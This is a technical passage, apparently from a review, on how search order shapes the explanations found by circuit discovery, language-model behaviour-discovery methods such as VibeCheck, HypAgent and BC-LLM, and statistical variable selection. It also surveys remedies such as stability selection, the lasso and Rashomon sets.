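Searching for one circuit on two tasks combined can hide the difference between the circuits for each task. The same study mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

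Shuffling the testing order would not necessarily reveal that a circuit combines two mechanisms the model uses separately. Every order uses the same prompts, so ACDC could return the same combined circuit each time.

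## Finding behavioural tendencies in rounds

Behavioural decomposition splits a model's behaviour into separate tendencies, whereas a circuit lists parts. Each tendency is a plain statement, such as "uses more humour" or "rarely comments on ethics". Usually, a second language model reads a sample of outputs and proposes these statements, then software tests them and keeps some. The next round concentrates on the outputs that the accepted tendencies fail to explain.

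In regression and circuit pruning, all the candidates exist before the search begins, but here a tendency becomes a candidate only when the language model proposes it. An early choice can therefore keep a correlated tendency from being selected, either by lowering its score or by changing the examples in the next prompt so that the language model never proposes it.

### Searching the misclassified examples

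Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, applied this approach to pairs of language models. Their candidates are axes, such as formal to friendly, along which two answers to the same prompt can differ. The search has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads about 20 prompts with both models' answers, a few at a time, and proposes axes.
2. Two other language models judge which answer in each pair is higher on each axis, or call it a tie.
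3. The software drops an axis if the judges agree little more than chance would produce, or if neither model is consistently higher on it.
4. A logistic regression uses the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which answer.
5. GPT-4o reads pairs that the regression got wrong and proposes axes that are not yet on the list. Those that pass the same tests join it, and the cycle repeats.

Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real user conversations. After one round, the regression identified the right model in 68.7% of new pairs, and after three rounds in 80%. A fixed list of ten common differences reached 72.1%. The extra rounds therefore found real differences between the models, but accuracy in predicting which answer users preferred rose only from 60% to 61%.

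An invented example shows how a correlated tendency can go unnoticed. Suppose model A gives the friendlier answer in 80% of pairs and the funnier answer in 70%. Suppose also that the traits are correlated, with A funnier in 80% of the pairs where it is friendlier and in only 30% of the rest.

| Axis found first | Pairs it gets wrong | What those pairs show |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 20% | A is funnier in 30% |
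| Humour | 30% | A is friendlier in 53% |

If the search finds humour first, A is friendlier in barely more than half of the pairs in the next prompt, so friendliness, the stronger of the two tendencies, looks like chance. If it finds friendliness first, A looks less funny in the next prompt, even though it is funnier overall. Keeping only the errors distorts the results more than ordinary subtraction does, because it selects the pairs where the first trait points the wrong way, and a correlated trait tends to point the wrong way in the same pairs.

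VibeCheck has some protection, because its axes have no fixed direction and it scores them on a separate validation set. If GPT-4o did propose humour, the axis would pass validation with the right sign, whereas a method that took a tendency's direction from the errors alone could report it backwards. The remaining risk for VibeCheck is in which axes GPT-4o proposes.

The prompts also tell GPT-4o to avoid axes already on the list and to merge similar ones, but some repeats remain. When Dunlap and colleagues compared answers from GPT-3.5 with answers written by people, three of their ten axes were that GPT's answers are longer and more informative, more thorough and detailed, and more comprehensive. All three match a single finding from an earlier study with human annotators. Two other findings from that study, including that GPT may make up facts, match none of the ten axes. The researchers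 attribute those gaps to GPT-4o's weakness as a proposer, but versions of one tendency also fill three of the ten places on the list.

### What later systems do with an accepted statement

In some later systems, accepted statements are not permanent. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), for example, a language model proposes about 90 features per round. The prompt contains the best features so far and a record of all earlier ones, to prevent duplicates. Each round then selects from the whole pool again, so an early feature can be dropped. While it remains selected, though, it influences what the language model proposes next.

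Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, also make the final choice of criteria after discovery. They decompose human preferences about texts, such as which papers a conference accepts or which jokes readers vote for, across 42 prediction tasks. One of their four discovery methods works in rounds, giving a language model texts that were misclassified. The researchers pool the criteria from all four methods and choose among them with a sparse regression.

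They also estimate an upper limit on how much the criteria nobody has found could add:

undiscovered value ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ) + slack

G is the improvement from the latest round, and μ is the estimated probability that the next proposal is new. If each further round brought μ times the gain of the one before, the gains from all further rounds would add up to the first term. For example, if G is one percentage point and μ is 0.2, the first term is 0.25 percentage points. The formula relies on rounds finding criteria roughly in order of value, and the slack allows for a few valuable ones that are found late.

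Value here means added predictive performance, so a criterion that overlaps heavily with an accepted one has little value, even if people use it when they judge. The limit is useful for deciding whether a list predicts preferences well enough, but it can't show that the list includes all the reasons behind them.

Other systems generate all the candidates first, then choose greedily among them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked language models for principles that would explain people's choices between pairs of answers. They then added 30 principles one at a time, each time taking the one that most improved a majority vote on the training data. By design, this favours principles that correct the others' errors and crowds out near-duplicates. An early choice can't affect which principles the language model proposes, because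 it has already proposed them.

The majority vote matched 69.5% of the choices in the training data but only 60.7% of new ones, which suggests that the selection partly fitted noise. Clifford and colleagues also found that different ways of discovering principles can produce lists that differ considerably in meaning but reproduce the choices about equally well.

Explanations written in plain language have a problem that regression doesn't, because a statement's meaning depends on who applies it. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured in about 72% of cases. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs in about 81%. The same sentence may therefore mean different things in two lists, and a comparison of lists found in different orders would have to allow for this.

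A method can also deal with repetition after collecting its findings. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) writes judging criteria from individual preference pairs, compresses the accumulated criteria into a small, varied set, and repeats the two steps. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method without rounds. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt, and the software then groups similar differences and summarizes each group. An earlier finding therefore cannot hide a later one, although a strong tendency may still fill several groups.

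A method can also test each statement separately. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one difference, which the software then tests on prompts the language model hasn't seen. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works in rounds but also tests each statement against its own null hypothesis, with fresh queries to the model. Accepting one statement doesn't reduce the evidence for another, so two correlated tendencies can both pass. Order can still matter a little, because the number of queries is limited and earlier results influence which statement the software tests next.

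Madras and colleagues are mainly concerned with statements that aren't true at all. On five tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, they estimated that 40% to 95% of the behaviours reported by existing language-model methods were false discoveries. A statistical filter reduced the proportion to around the 10% target but also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. Their method, DISCO, found more true behaviours than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

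These error rates matter for any study of discovery order. Two lists of mostly false statements will differ even if order has no effect, just as noise variables make stepwise regression look unstable.

### HypAgent: subtracting each discovery

When the target is a number, the next round can work directly on the residual. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, start with an ordinary statistical model, then have language-model agents read its largest errors and write formulas for what it misses. On a task that predicts how much protein a cell extract produces, one agent noticed that a linear model's predictions were too low when two ingredients were both plentiful, so it added a term multiplying their amounts. The agents' corrections raised R² from 0.41 to 0.65.

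The agents work in parallel on the same errors, so no agent's formula can hide a pattern from another agent. But the statistical model always comes first, and the formulas describe only how behaviour departs from its predictions. Rezaei and Krishnan found that the gains were largest when this first model was weak, since a stronger one leaves less structure to find.

The nearest thing to a controlled test of subtraction between rounds is HypAgent, which *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduced. It explains outcomes in synthetic tables of data and not a model's behaviour, but its search has the same form:

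1. A language model reads some rows, the accepted and rejected hypotheses and a summary of the residual, then proposes six directions to investigate.
2. HypAgent groups 1,000 observations by each direction's main variable and calculates the share of the residual's variance that lies between the groups. It discards shares below 2% and selects the largest of the rest.
3. The language model analyses the full table and turns the selected direction into a precise claim. One might be that the risk of losing a customer rises by six percentage points once 47 days have passed since the last purchase.
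4. The software checks the direction of the effect and whether more than two percentage points of it survive adjustment for the 12 variables most correlated with the one in the claim.
5. If the claim passes, it joins the list and HypAgent recalculates the residual. The search ends when none of the six proposals reaches 2%.

The recalculation fits the original outcome using all the variables named in the accepted claims together. This resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, and it keeps HypAgent from subtracting the shared part of two overlapping claims twice. The joint fit revises the weights but never removes a claim from the list.

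The fit also uses the variables in the accepted claims, not the claims themselves. Suppose an accepted claim is that the effect of a discount depends on the customer's age. HypAgent then subtracts everything that age explains on its own, including the effect of any separate mechanism involving age that has not yet been described. The claimed interaction stays in the residual, because the fit adds up separate terms for discount and age.

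OpenHypBench, the benchmark used to test HypAgent, has 15 tables, each with up to ten million rows and 53 to 65 variables. The tables contain 351 planted mechanisms, along with decoys. A decoy correlates with a real cause because the two share an upstream variable, but it has no effect on the outcome. The evaluator has the equations behind each table, so it can test a claim by changing a variable and regenerating the outcome.

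The table compares HypAgent with Claude Code, which was the best of eight baselines, and with a version of HypAgent that skips the subtraction. Precision is the share of distinct claims that were correct, recall is the share of planted mechanisms found, and F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| HypAgent without subtraction | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
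| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Without subtraction, HypAgent produced 68.8% more duplicates and was hardly better than Claude Code. The evaluator removed duplicates before calculating precision, so counting the same claim twice can't explain the fall in precision from 0.47 to 0.32. Decoys may explain part of the fall, because without subtraction a decoy keeps the full score it gets from its association with a real cause.

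### Repetition or a lost cause

Without subtraction, later rounds can find the same strong explanation again, either in new words or through a near-duplicate variable. Subtraction prevents much of this, but it also removes the signal of a second true cause that correlates with the first.

The invented variables x1 and x2 from the regression sections show how HypAgent would treat such a cause. Both influence the target, and their correlation is 0.90. Before any subtraction, x2 accounts for about 34% of the target's variance. Once x1 is on the list, x2 accounts for only 0.25% of the residual's variance. HypAgent's coarse groups would leave some of x1's signal in the residual, which might raise x2's figure to about 1%, still below the 2% threshold. If the correlation were 0.7, x2 would score at least 4% and pass the threshold.

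Suppose a decoy also has a correlation of 0.90 with x1 and resembles the target only because of that correlation. It scores 29% at first and 0% once x1 is accepted. HypAgent would rightly discard the decoy, but it would wrongly discard x2 at the same step.

The adjustment in step 4 could tell x2 and the decoy apart. It would very likely include x1 among its 12 variables, and would then give x2 a weight of about 0.21 and the decoy a weight of zero. But neither reaches step 4, because the 2% rule scores each variable without first removing what it shares with the accepted ones. More data wouldn't help. With a million rows, x2 would have a t statistic of about 115 in a regression that includes x1, but would still fall short of the 2% threshold, which is a share of variance.

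Correlated causes can also make a claim that HypAgent accepts inaccurate. HypAgent estimates the size of an effect by comparing outcomes at high and low values of a variable, without adjusting for other causes. Whichever variable came first, the estimate for x1 would include part of x2's influence and come out 46% too high. The evaluator normally accepts errors of up to 10%.

We don't know how often subtraction hid a true cause. HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms. In 87 cases it found a relevant variable but described the wrong kind of relationship, in 32 it got the size wrong, and in 53 it missed the variable. The appendix to *Searching for What Matters* charts these categories but doesn't show which misses were due to subtraction.

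The 53 missed variables, 15% of all the planted mechanisms, are the most obvious place to look for errors caused by subtraction. Some of them must have other explanations. The language model may never have proposed the variable, or the variable's effect may reverse between two groups, which can bring its score in step 2 close to zero even with nothing subtracted. Subtraction could also explain some of the 87 wrong descriptions, if an accepted claim had already accounted for part of a variable's signal.

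Subtraction clearly helped overall on this benchmark. Recall was 12 percentage points higher with it, a net gain of about 42 mechanisms after allowing for any that it hid. HypAgent's F1 also rose from 0.47 with five planted mechanisms to about 0.63 with 50, whereas one might expect it to fall if subtraction often hid true causes. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers varied the number of causes but not how strongly the causes correlated with each other.

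### BC-LLM: giving up an early choice

A search can avoid repetition without making its early choices permanent. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, present BC-LLM, which predicts a label from a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a medical note mentions smoking. It keeps the length of the list fixed and revises one place at a time:

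1. Drop one question from the list.
2. In a random half of the data, find the phrases that best predict the label beyond what the remaining questions explain.
3. Ask a language model to turn these phrases into about ten candidate questions, and to answer each one for every record.
4. Pick a candidate, favouring those that predict well, and compare it with the dropped question on the other half of the data.
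5. Replace the old question or restore it, with a probability that depends on the comparison.

A near-duplicate of another question on the list adds little in step 4, so it tends to lose its place. The dropped question has to compete for its place again each time its turn comes. Because step 5 involves chance, a slightly worse question sometimes wins.

If a list has room for only one of x1 and x2, and half of 100 observations are held out, a simplified version of this rule would accept a proposed swap from x1 to x2 about 40% of the time. It would always accept the reverse swap. Over many rounds, both variables would appear, x1 more often than x2, while forward selection would report only x1.

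Feng and colleagues saw this behaviour in medical notes with outcomes they had simulated from five known factors. BC-LLM kept several versions of the smoking question that fit the data almost equally well. The researchers consider this desirable because a reader sees one uncertain finding with several possible wordings.

To test the effect of order, they mainly compare with a method they call boosting. Like VibeCheck, it shows a language model the cases that the current list of questions gets wrong, then adds new questions without being able to revise earlier ones. In another baseline, the language model proposes questions only once. The table gives accuracy at telling apart related bird species, averaged over 37 families, and the AUC for predicting which heart-failure patients return to hospital. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a patient who returns above one who doesn't.

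| | BC-LLM | Boosting | One set of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 53.8% | 64.0% |
| Birds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.5% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Return to hospital, AUC | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

BC-LLM came first each time, but its lead over boosting on the bird data shrank from 14 points to 2.5 when the researchers changed the language model. The hospital result comes from only 500 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, while no other method scored above 2.1.

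On the simulated outcomes, BC-LLM also recovered the known factors better than the other methods. Its lead in prediction grew with more data, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its ability to refine its questions. They say boosting is weaker because it can't revise earlier questions and because its language model is given only a few misclassified cases per round, while BC-LLM's proposals draw on phrases from half the data.

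BC-LLM also combines the predictions of many lists, while boosting uses a single list. Averaging alone made forward selection more accurate in Breiman's simulations. The comparison therefore supports BC-LLM as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing early choices.

Replacing one question at a time can miss a better set of questions. In Oosterhoff's four-variable example, a better pair than the greedy one exists, but any single swap away from the greedy pair makes the fit worse. With 100 observations and half held out, a search using a similar acceptance rule would accept the worse fit needed to reach the better pair about once in 37,000 attempts.

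Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough data, BC-LLM's long-run distribution concentrates on the best lists even if the language model's proposals are poor. But their experiments were short, with at most five passes through the list, and began with a greedy pass that always took the best-scoring candidate. An early choice that can be corrected only by replacing two entries at once could therefore easily survive.

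### No rerun in another order

None of the papers on VibeCheck, HypAgent and BC-LLM reports rerunning the search in a different order with everything else fixed. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different axes, but the language model's output also varies between those runs. The confidence intervals for HypAgent come from resampling the 15 tables, so they don't show how much a second run on the same table would differ.

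OpenHypBench would suit a direct test of order effects because the evaluator knows which mechanisms were planted. A researcher could save the six proposals from the first round, make HypAgent pursue the runner-up instead of the winner, and record which planted mechanisms appear in or disappear from the final list. The researcher would also need several unchanged reruns, because the language model's proposals vary by chance and that variation alone could change the list.

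## Methods that reduce or reveal the order effect

Making the search add the runner-up first, as suggested for HypAgent, measures an order effect directly, but only for one choice at a time. Statisticians have developed four broader methods for variable selection: taking smaller steps, resampling the data, excluding candidates the search has already found, and reporting several explanations instead of one. Resampling and exclusion only require a search that can be rerun, so they also work for circuits and stated tendencies.

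### Taking smaller steps

Forward selection crowds out correlated variables because it gives the first one its full weight before considering the others again. Forward stagewise regression starts with the same variable but moves more cautiously:

1. Find the variable with the highest score, meaning the largest covariance with the residual, ignoring the sign.
2. Change its weight by a small fixed amount, such as 0.01, in the direction that reduces the residual.
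3. Recalculate the residual and repeat until every score is close to zero, or stop earlier to keep the list short.

Efron and colleagues point out that a step as large as the score itself would turn this procedure into classic forward selection.

In the invented example, x1 and x2 have correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the target and 0.90 with each other. Smaller steps raise x1's weight gradually, and each increase lowers x1's score by the same amount and x2's score by nine-tenths as much. When x1's weight reaches 0.20, both scores are 0.40. The two weights then grow together and end at 0.41 and 0.21, as in the full regression. Forward selection instead raises x1's weight to 0.60 in one step, which leaves x2 with a score of 0.04.

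Least angle regression follows the same path in fewer steps. It calculates how far x1's weight can grow before another variable's score equals x1's, jumps to that point, and then moves both weights so that the scores stay equal. On the diabetes data, Efron and colleagues used 6,000 stagewise steps, while least angle regression needs ten, one for each variable. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) calls it a "democratic" alternative to forward selection.

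A small change to least angle regression produces the lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute weights. The procedure drops a variable if its weight returns to zero, so an early choice is not permanent. In the earlier example with three-coordinate atoms, the signal consisted of a and b, but the composite atom c had the highest score. On the lasso path, c's weight grows to 0.80 and then falls to zero as a and b replace it. But it reaches zero only when the penalty does, so a lasso with any penalty strong enough to shorten the list would still include c.

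### Why the lasso may keep only one

The lasso can also leave out one of two correlated variables. In the invented pair, x1 enters when the penalty falls to 0.60 and x2 enters when it falls to 0.40, so the lasso selects only x1 at any penalty between those values. A third variable, unrelated to both and with a correlation of 0.45 with the target, would enter before x2, even though x2's correlation with the target is 0.58. This is because x2's score falls as x1's weight grows, while the unrelated variable's score stays the same.

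Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso. In their setting, the target depends on a hidden variable, a slightly weaker visible variable, and noise. The analyst sees two equally good, nearly identical measurements of the hidden variable. As the sample grows, the probability that the lasso selects one of these measurements first and the weaker variable second approaches 1, and each measurement is equally likely to come first. The proof covers a narrow range of strengths for the hidden variable, because a much stronger one could lead the lasso to select both measurements before the weaker variable. For prediction, selecting one measurement is right, since the second adds almost nothing.

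The elastic net adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes it cheaper to divide a weight between two similar variables than to give it all to one. In the invented pair, once both variables are in, x1's weight exceeds x2's by

(r_y1 − r_y2) / (1 − r_12 + κ)

where κ is the strength of the squared penalty. With κ = 0, the method is the lasso and the gap is 0.20. With κ = 1, which would halve the weight of a variable on its own, the gap is 0.02 and x2 joins almost at once. The elastic net also settles exact ties. If two variables are identical, the lasso has many equally good solutions and the software's processing order may decide between them, while the elastic net has one solution, with equal weights.

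However, the elastic net hides real differences between the variables. With κ = 1 and almost no absolute-value penalty, the weights are 0.21 and 0.19, although x1 has about twice the influence of x2. A decoy with no influence but a correlation of 0.90 with x1 would get a weight of 0.17, against 0.22 for x1. In *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) similarly criticize the elastic net for often keeping several redundant variables from the same group, which produces long lists that are hard to interpret.

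Smaller steps don't necessarily improve predictions. A simulation in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* had 60 observations of 1,000 variables, divided into groups of 20 with correlations of 0.95 within each group. The lasso's weights fluctuated widely towards the end of its path, while the forward stagewise weights changed smoothly, but the two methods reached about the same minimum prediction error.

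### Resampling and the split vote

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned inclusion frequencies into a selection rule. The rule works with forward selection, matching pursuit, the lasso and many other searches:

1. Draw many random subsamples, each containing half the observations.
2. Run the same search on each.
3. Keep the variables whose inclusion frequency reaches a cutoff, such as 80%.

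If the search selects q of p variables on average and the cutoff is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)·p)

For example, if a search selects five of 100 variables and the cutoff is 90%, the limit is 0.31 false selections. The proof assumes that the search does no worse than random guessing and that all the noise variables are equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the second assumption is stronger than one would like.

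One test of stability selection used data on the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes and the production of vitamin B2. The values for all but six genes were scrambled across the samples, so only those six could have a real connection with the vitamin. A lasso tuned for prediction included 14 scrambled genes. The first four genes chosen by stability selection were all unscrambled, and a version that also randomised the lasso's selection process ranked all six unscrambled genes ahead of the scrambled ones.

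Stability selection is good at removing noise, but it can also remove a strong signal that several variables share. Shah and Samworth, quoted by Faletto and Bien, wrote that correlated variables "split the vote". *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which every resample includes one or the other of two variables, but neither appears in much more than half of the resamples. An analyst who looks at each variable's inclusion frequency separately may judge both unimportant. Diabetes and triglycerides showed a weaker form of this pattern in the Austrian health data.

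The invented pair would also split the selections. In subsamples of 50, forward selection would choose x1 about 65% of the time and x2 about 35%, and seldom both. With a cutoff of 80%, stability selection would usually report neither. Lowering the cutoff is a poor remedy, because the upper limit on false selections grows toward infinity as the cutoff approaches 50%. *Integrated path stability selection* (2024) found the method too conservative even at ordinary cutoffs. In simulations it usually made no false selections but missed many real variables.

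Faletto and Bien's simulation shows how much a split vote can worsen prediction. They generated 200 observations of 100 variables. Ten variables were noisy measurements of one strong hidden signal, ten had weaker effects, and the other 80 were noise. Each of the ten measurements would have predicted better alone than any variable outside the group, but they had lower inclusion frequencies than many weaker variables. Lists of variables chosen by inclusion frequency predicted worse than the lasso's lists at most lengths.

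Stability selection gave the most consistent lists at most lengths because it left out the measurements of the strongest signal every time. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

### Counting groups instead of variables

Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested counting how often a search selects at least one member of a group of variables, and Faletto and Bien later developed this idea into cluster stability selection. The analyst supplies groups of correlated variables or estimates them from the data, and the method ranks the groups by how often the search selects at least one member. It represents each group by an average of its members or by the member selected most often.

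For x1 and x2, the group's frequency would be close to 100%. In Faletto and Bien's simulation, the version that keeps one member per group predicted better than stability selection and was more accurate and more consistent than the lasso. They also tested the method on 1,058 samples of a small plant, using 1,000 genetic markers to predict flowering time. Over 100 random splits of the data, the best predictions came from cluster stability selection with members weighted by how often the lasso selected them.

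The method depends on having the right groups. It also treats the members of a group as measurements of the same thing, so it would not reveal that x1 and x2 are separate causes with different weights.

Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed groups by giving partial votes. In feature subspace stability selection, a variable gets a full vote from each subsample that selects it. Otherwise, its vote is the share of its variance that the selected variables can reproduce. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, a subsample that selects only x1 gives x2 a vote of 0.9² = 0.81. When 65% of subsamples select only x1 and 35% select only x2, x1 scores 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93 and x2 scores 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.81 ≈ 0.88.

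| Explanation | Ordinary inclusion frequency | Stability with partial votes |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| x2 alone | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| x1 and x2 together | close to 0 | 0.05 |

The score for the pair is low because almost no subsample supports the part of x2 that differs from x1. At a threshold of 0.80, the method would therefore return two explanations, x1 alone and x2 alone. It builds each explanation one variable at a time, but it follows many random paths, which reveals alternatives that the first path alone could miss. Each path stops when adding any other variable would make the explanation unstable.

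Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated data, using a threshold of 0.80 for each. Stability selection returned no variables and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection returned eight variables and had an error of 9.20, while the new method returned 12 and had an error of 0.32.

The new method's advantage was smaller in a harder test with 200 variables and weaker signals, where the researchers used an approximate best-subset search on each subsample. Running that search once, without resampling, gave the same test error as the new method, 0.19. The new method still reduced the number of false selections from 0.77 to 0.08, and its lists were more consistent across datasets. The comparison used a greedy version that follows only the best-scoring path and returns one list, so it didn't test the benefit of reporting alternatives.

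Partial votes can also support the wrong variable. If every subsample selected x1, a decoy correlated 0.90 with x1 would score 0.81 and pass the threshold without ever being selected. Zhang and colleagues accept this substitution because telling near-duplicates apart may require a very large sample. Their lists therefore show which variables could replace one another in prediction, but an analyst needs other evidence to find out which of them the system uses.

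### Excluding what the search found first

The exclusion test described at the start is a more direct way to look for substitutes. The analyst forbids the first candidate found, repeats the search with everything else unchanged, and compares the two fits.

In the invented pair, forbidding x1 lowers the R² of a one-variable explanation only from 0.360 to 0.336, so x2 is a close substitute.

Models with similar fits can still make different predictions. The predictions from x1 and x2 typically differ by about a quarter of the target's standard deviation, because the variables are not identical, so individual predictions are worth comparing as well as R². In *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, Ma and Sun (2026) retrain a model without each feature in turn and average the squared change in its predictions.

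Retraining without x1 produces a different system, which may rely on x2 even if the original ignored x2. To explain the original system, the analyst should leave it unchanged and forbid x1 only in the explanation.

Scrambling a variable's values without searching again is not an adequate shortcut. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive what happens in a linear model with two variables that are equally correlated with the target. If that correlation is τ and the variables' correlation with each other is c, scrambling one of them raises the squared error by

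2·(τ / (1 + c))²

With τ = 0.60, the increase is 0.72 when the variables are uncorrelated but only 0.20 when their correlation is 0.90. A third, unrelated variable with a correlation of 0.40 with the target would score 0.32 and appear more important than either. An analyst who discarded the two lowest-scoring variables at once would lose both members of the pair. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend removing one variable at a time and recalculating the scores. After one of the pair is removed, the other's score rises to 0.72.

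The exclusion test can fail if the second search misses the same explanations as the first. In Miller's four-row dataset, a search that excludes X3 but still adds one variable at a time finds nothing, so X3 looks necessary. A search that also tries pairs would find the perfect explanation, X1 and X2.

The number of earlier choices the analyst excludes at once also matters. Statnikov and Aliferis found with gene signatures that removing all of them can delete a variable that every remaining explanation needs. Excluding one candidate at a time avoids this but can miss alternatives that appear only when two are excluded together. For a list of ten candidates, excluding each one takes ten further searches, and excluding every pair takes 45 more. The overlap penalty used for circuits discourages reuse without forbidding it.

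Random exclusion spreads this work over many runs. In *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) draw a random subset of both the variables and the observations for each run. If each run contains half of a large set of variables, x1 is absent from about half of the runs that contain x2. With subsamples of 50 observations, forward selection would then choose x2 in about 67% of the runs that contain it, instead of 35%.

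Ma and Sun study a related version of forward selection that considers only a random subset of features at each step and averages the predictions from many runs. They prove that smaller subsets give a stronger guarantee that removing one feature will change the predictions only slightly. As with Breiman's averaged models, the predictions are stable, but the method doesn't produce a short list of features.

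### Reporting a set of near-equal explanations

If several explanations fit almost equally well, an analyst can report all of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. It contains every model f in a chosen class whose expected loss L is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's:

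L(f) ≤ L(reference) + ε

The method measures how many times larger each good model's loss becomes when one variable is scrambled, and reports the smallest and largest values as a range. If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies on that variable. If the minimum is low and the maximum is high, some good models rely on it and others don't.

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they examined a class of models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

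The result depends heavily on the tolerance. The next table applies the definition to all linear regressions on x1 and x2, using the best regression as the reference. The reference's loss, which is the share of the variance it leaves unexplained, is 0.632.

| Tolerance | Possible weights of x1 | Possible weights of x2 | What a good model can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.05 to 0.37 | Neither variable |
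| 0.010 | 0.18 to 0.64 | −0.02 to 0.44 | x2 |
| 0.035 | −0.02 to 0.84 | −0.22 to 0.64 | Either one, but not both |

A tolerance of 0.005 makes both variables look necessary, while 0.035 makes them look interchangeable. Each answer is correct for its own definition of "almost as good", so the analyst should choose the tolerance before looking at the results and give a reason for it.

Sampling error is one possible reason for choosing a particular tolerance. With 100 observations, a t-statistic threshold of 2 corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.026, which makes x1 necessary and x2 optional. With 1,000 observations, the same threshold corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.0025, which makes both variables necessary. A tolerance based on practical importance, such as the largest error a doctor would consider harmless, would not shrink as the number of observations grows.

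A set of explanations is also harder to read than a single one. In the breast cancer data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, two pairs of nearly interchangeable genes produce four two-gene models. Ten such pairs would produce 1,024 models, too many to read one by one. Stating the choices, as in "one gene from each of these ten pairs", is shorter but works only if the choices are independent.

Separate ranges for each variable are also short, but they hide how the variables depend on each other. At a tolerance of 0.035, the table's ranges for the weights of x1 and x2 both include zero. But the two weights sum to between 0.43 and 0.81 in every good model, so they are never both zero. A reader who sees only the two ranges could wrongly conclude that neither variable matters.

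*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) proposes limiting this burden by returning a single model as often as possible, and several only when a small change in the data could alter the choice. This works best when there are few candidate models. No exhaustive method could come close to listing every near-equal circuit in a language model, and Fisher and colleagues describe even calculating their ranges for neural networks as an open problem.

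When analysts explain a fixed learned system, the set should contain explanations that match the system's outputs, and the loss should measure how far they depart from them. The analysts can then break some ties by running the system on new inputs. If the system is the full regression on x1 and x2, raising x1 by one unit with x2 fixed raises the output by 0.41. An explanation based only on x1 predicts a rise of 0.60, and one based only on x2 predicts no change, so the test rejects both.

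### Which cause each method can detect

Two runs can give different explanations because of chance in the sample, an arbitrary order of testing, or real redundancy in the system. The methods differ in which of these causes they can detect.

| Method | Chance in the sample | Arbitrary order | Real redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Not detected, because there is only one sample | Reduced but not measured | Sometimes visible, when both substitutes enter |
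| Resampling | Detected | Not detected if every run uses the same order | Suggested by candidates that replace each other |
| Exclusion | Not detected without new samples | Not detected, although it can find what the order left out | Detected if the second search can find the substitute |
| A set of near-equal explanations | Included if the tolerance reflects sampling error | Avoided if the search for the set is exhaustive | Detected, within the chosen tolerance |

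Isolating the effect of an arbitrary order requires shuffling the order while keeping everything else fixed, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-2's attention heads. None of the four does this. Averaging over orders removes the dependence on any one order, but it doesn't show which candidates can replace each other. Replacing accepted concepts, as BC-LLM does, can correct an early choice, but it doesn't show whether order caused that choice.

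Resampling and exclusion are most informative together. Resampling shows that x1 and x2 seldom appear in the same list, and exclusion shows how much of the fit each provides without the other. Collecting more data helps to distinguish chance from redundancy. With enough observations, forward selection would reliably choose x1 first and then add x2. If the two variables were exact substitutes, it would report only one of them, however large the sample.
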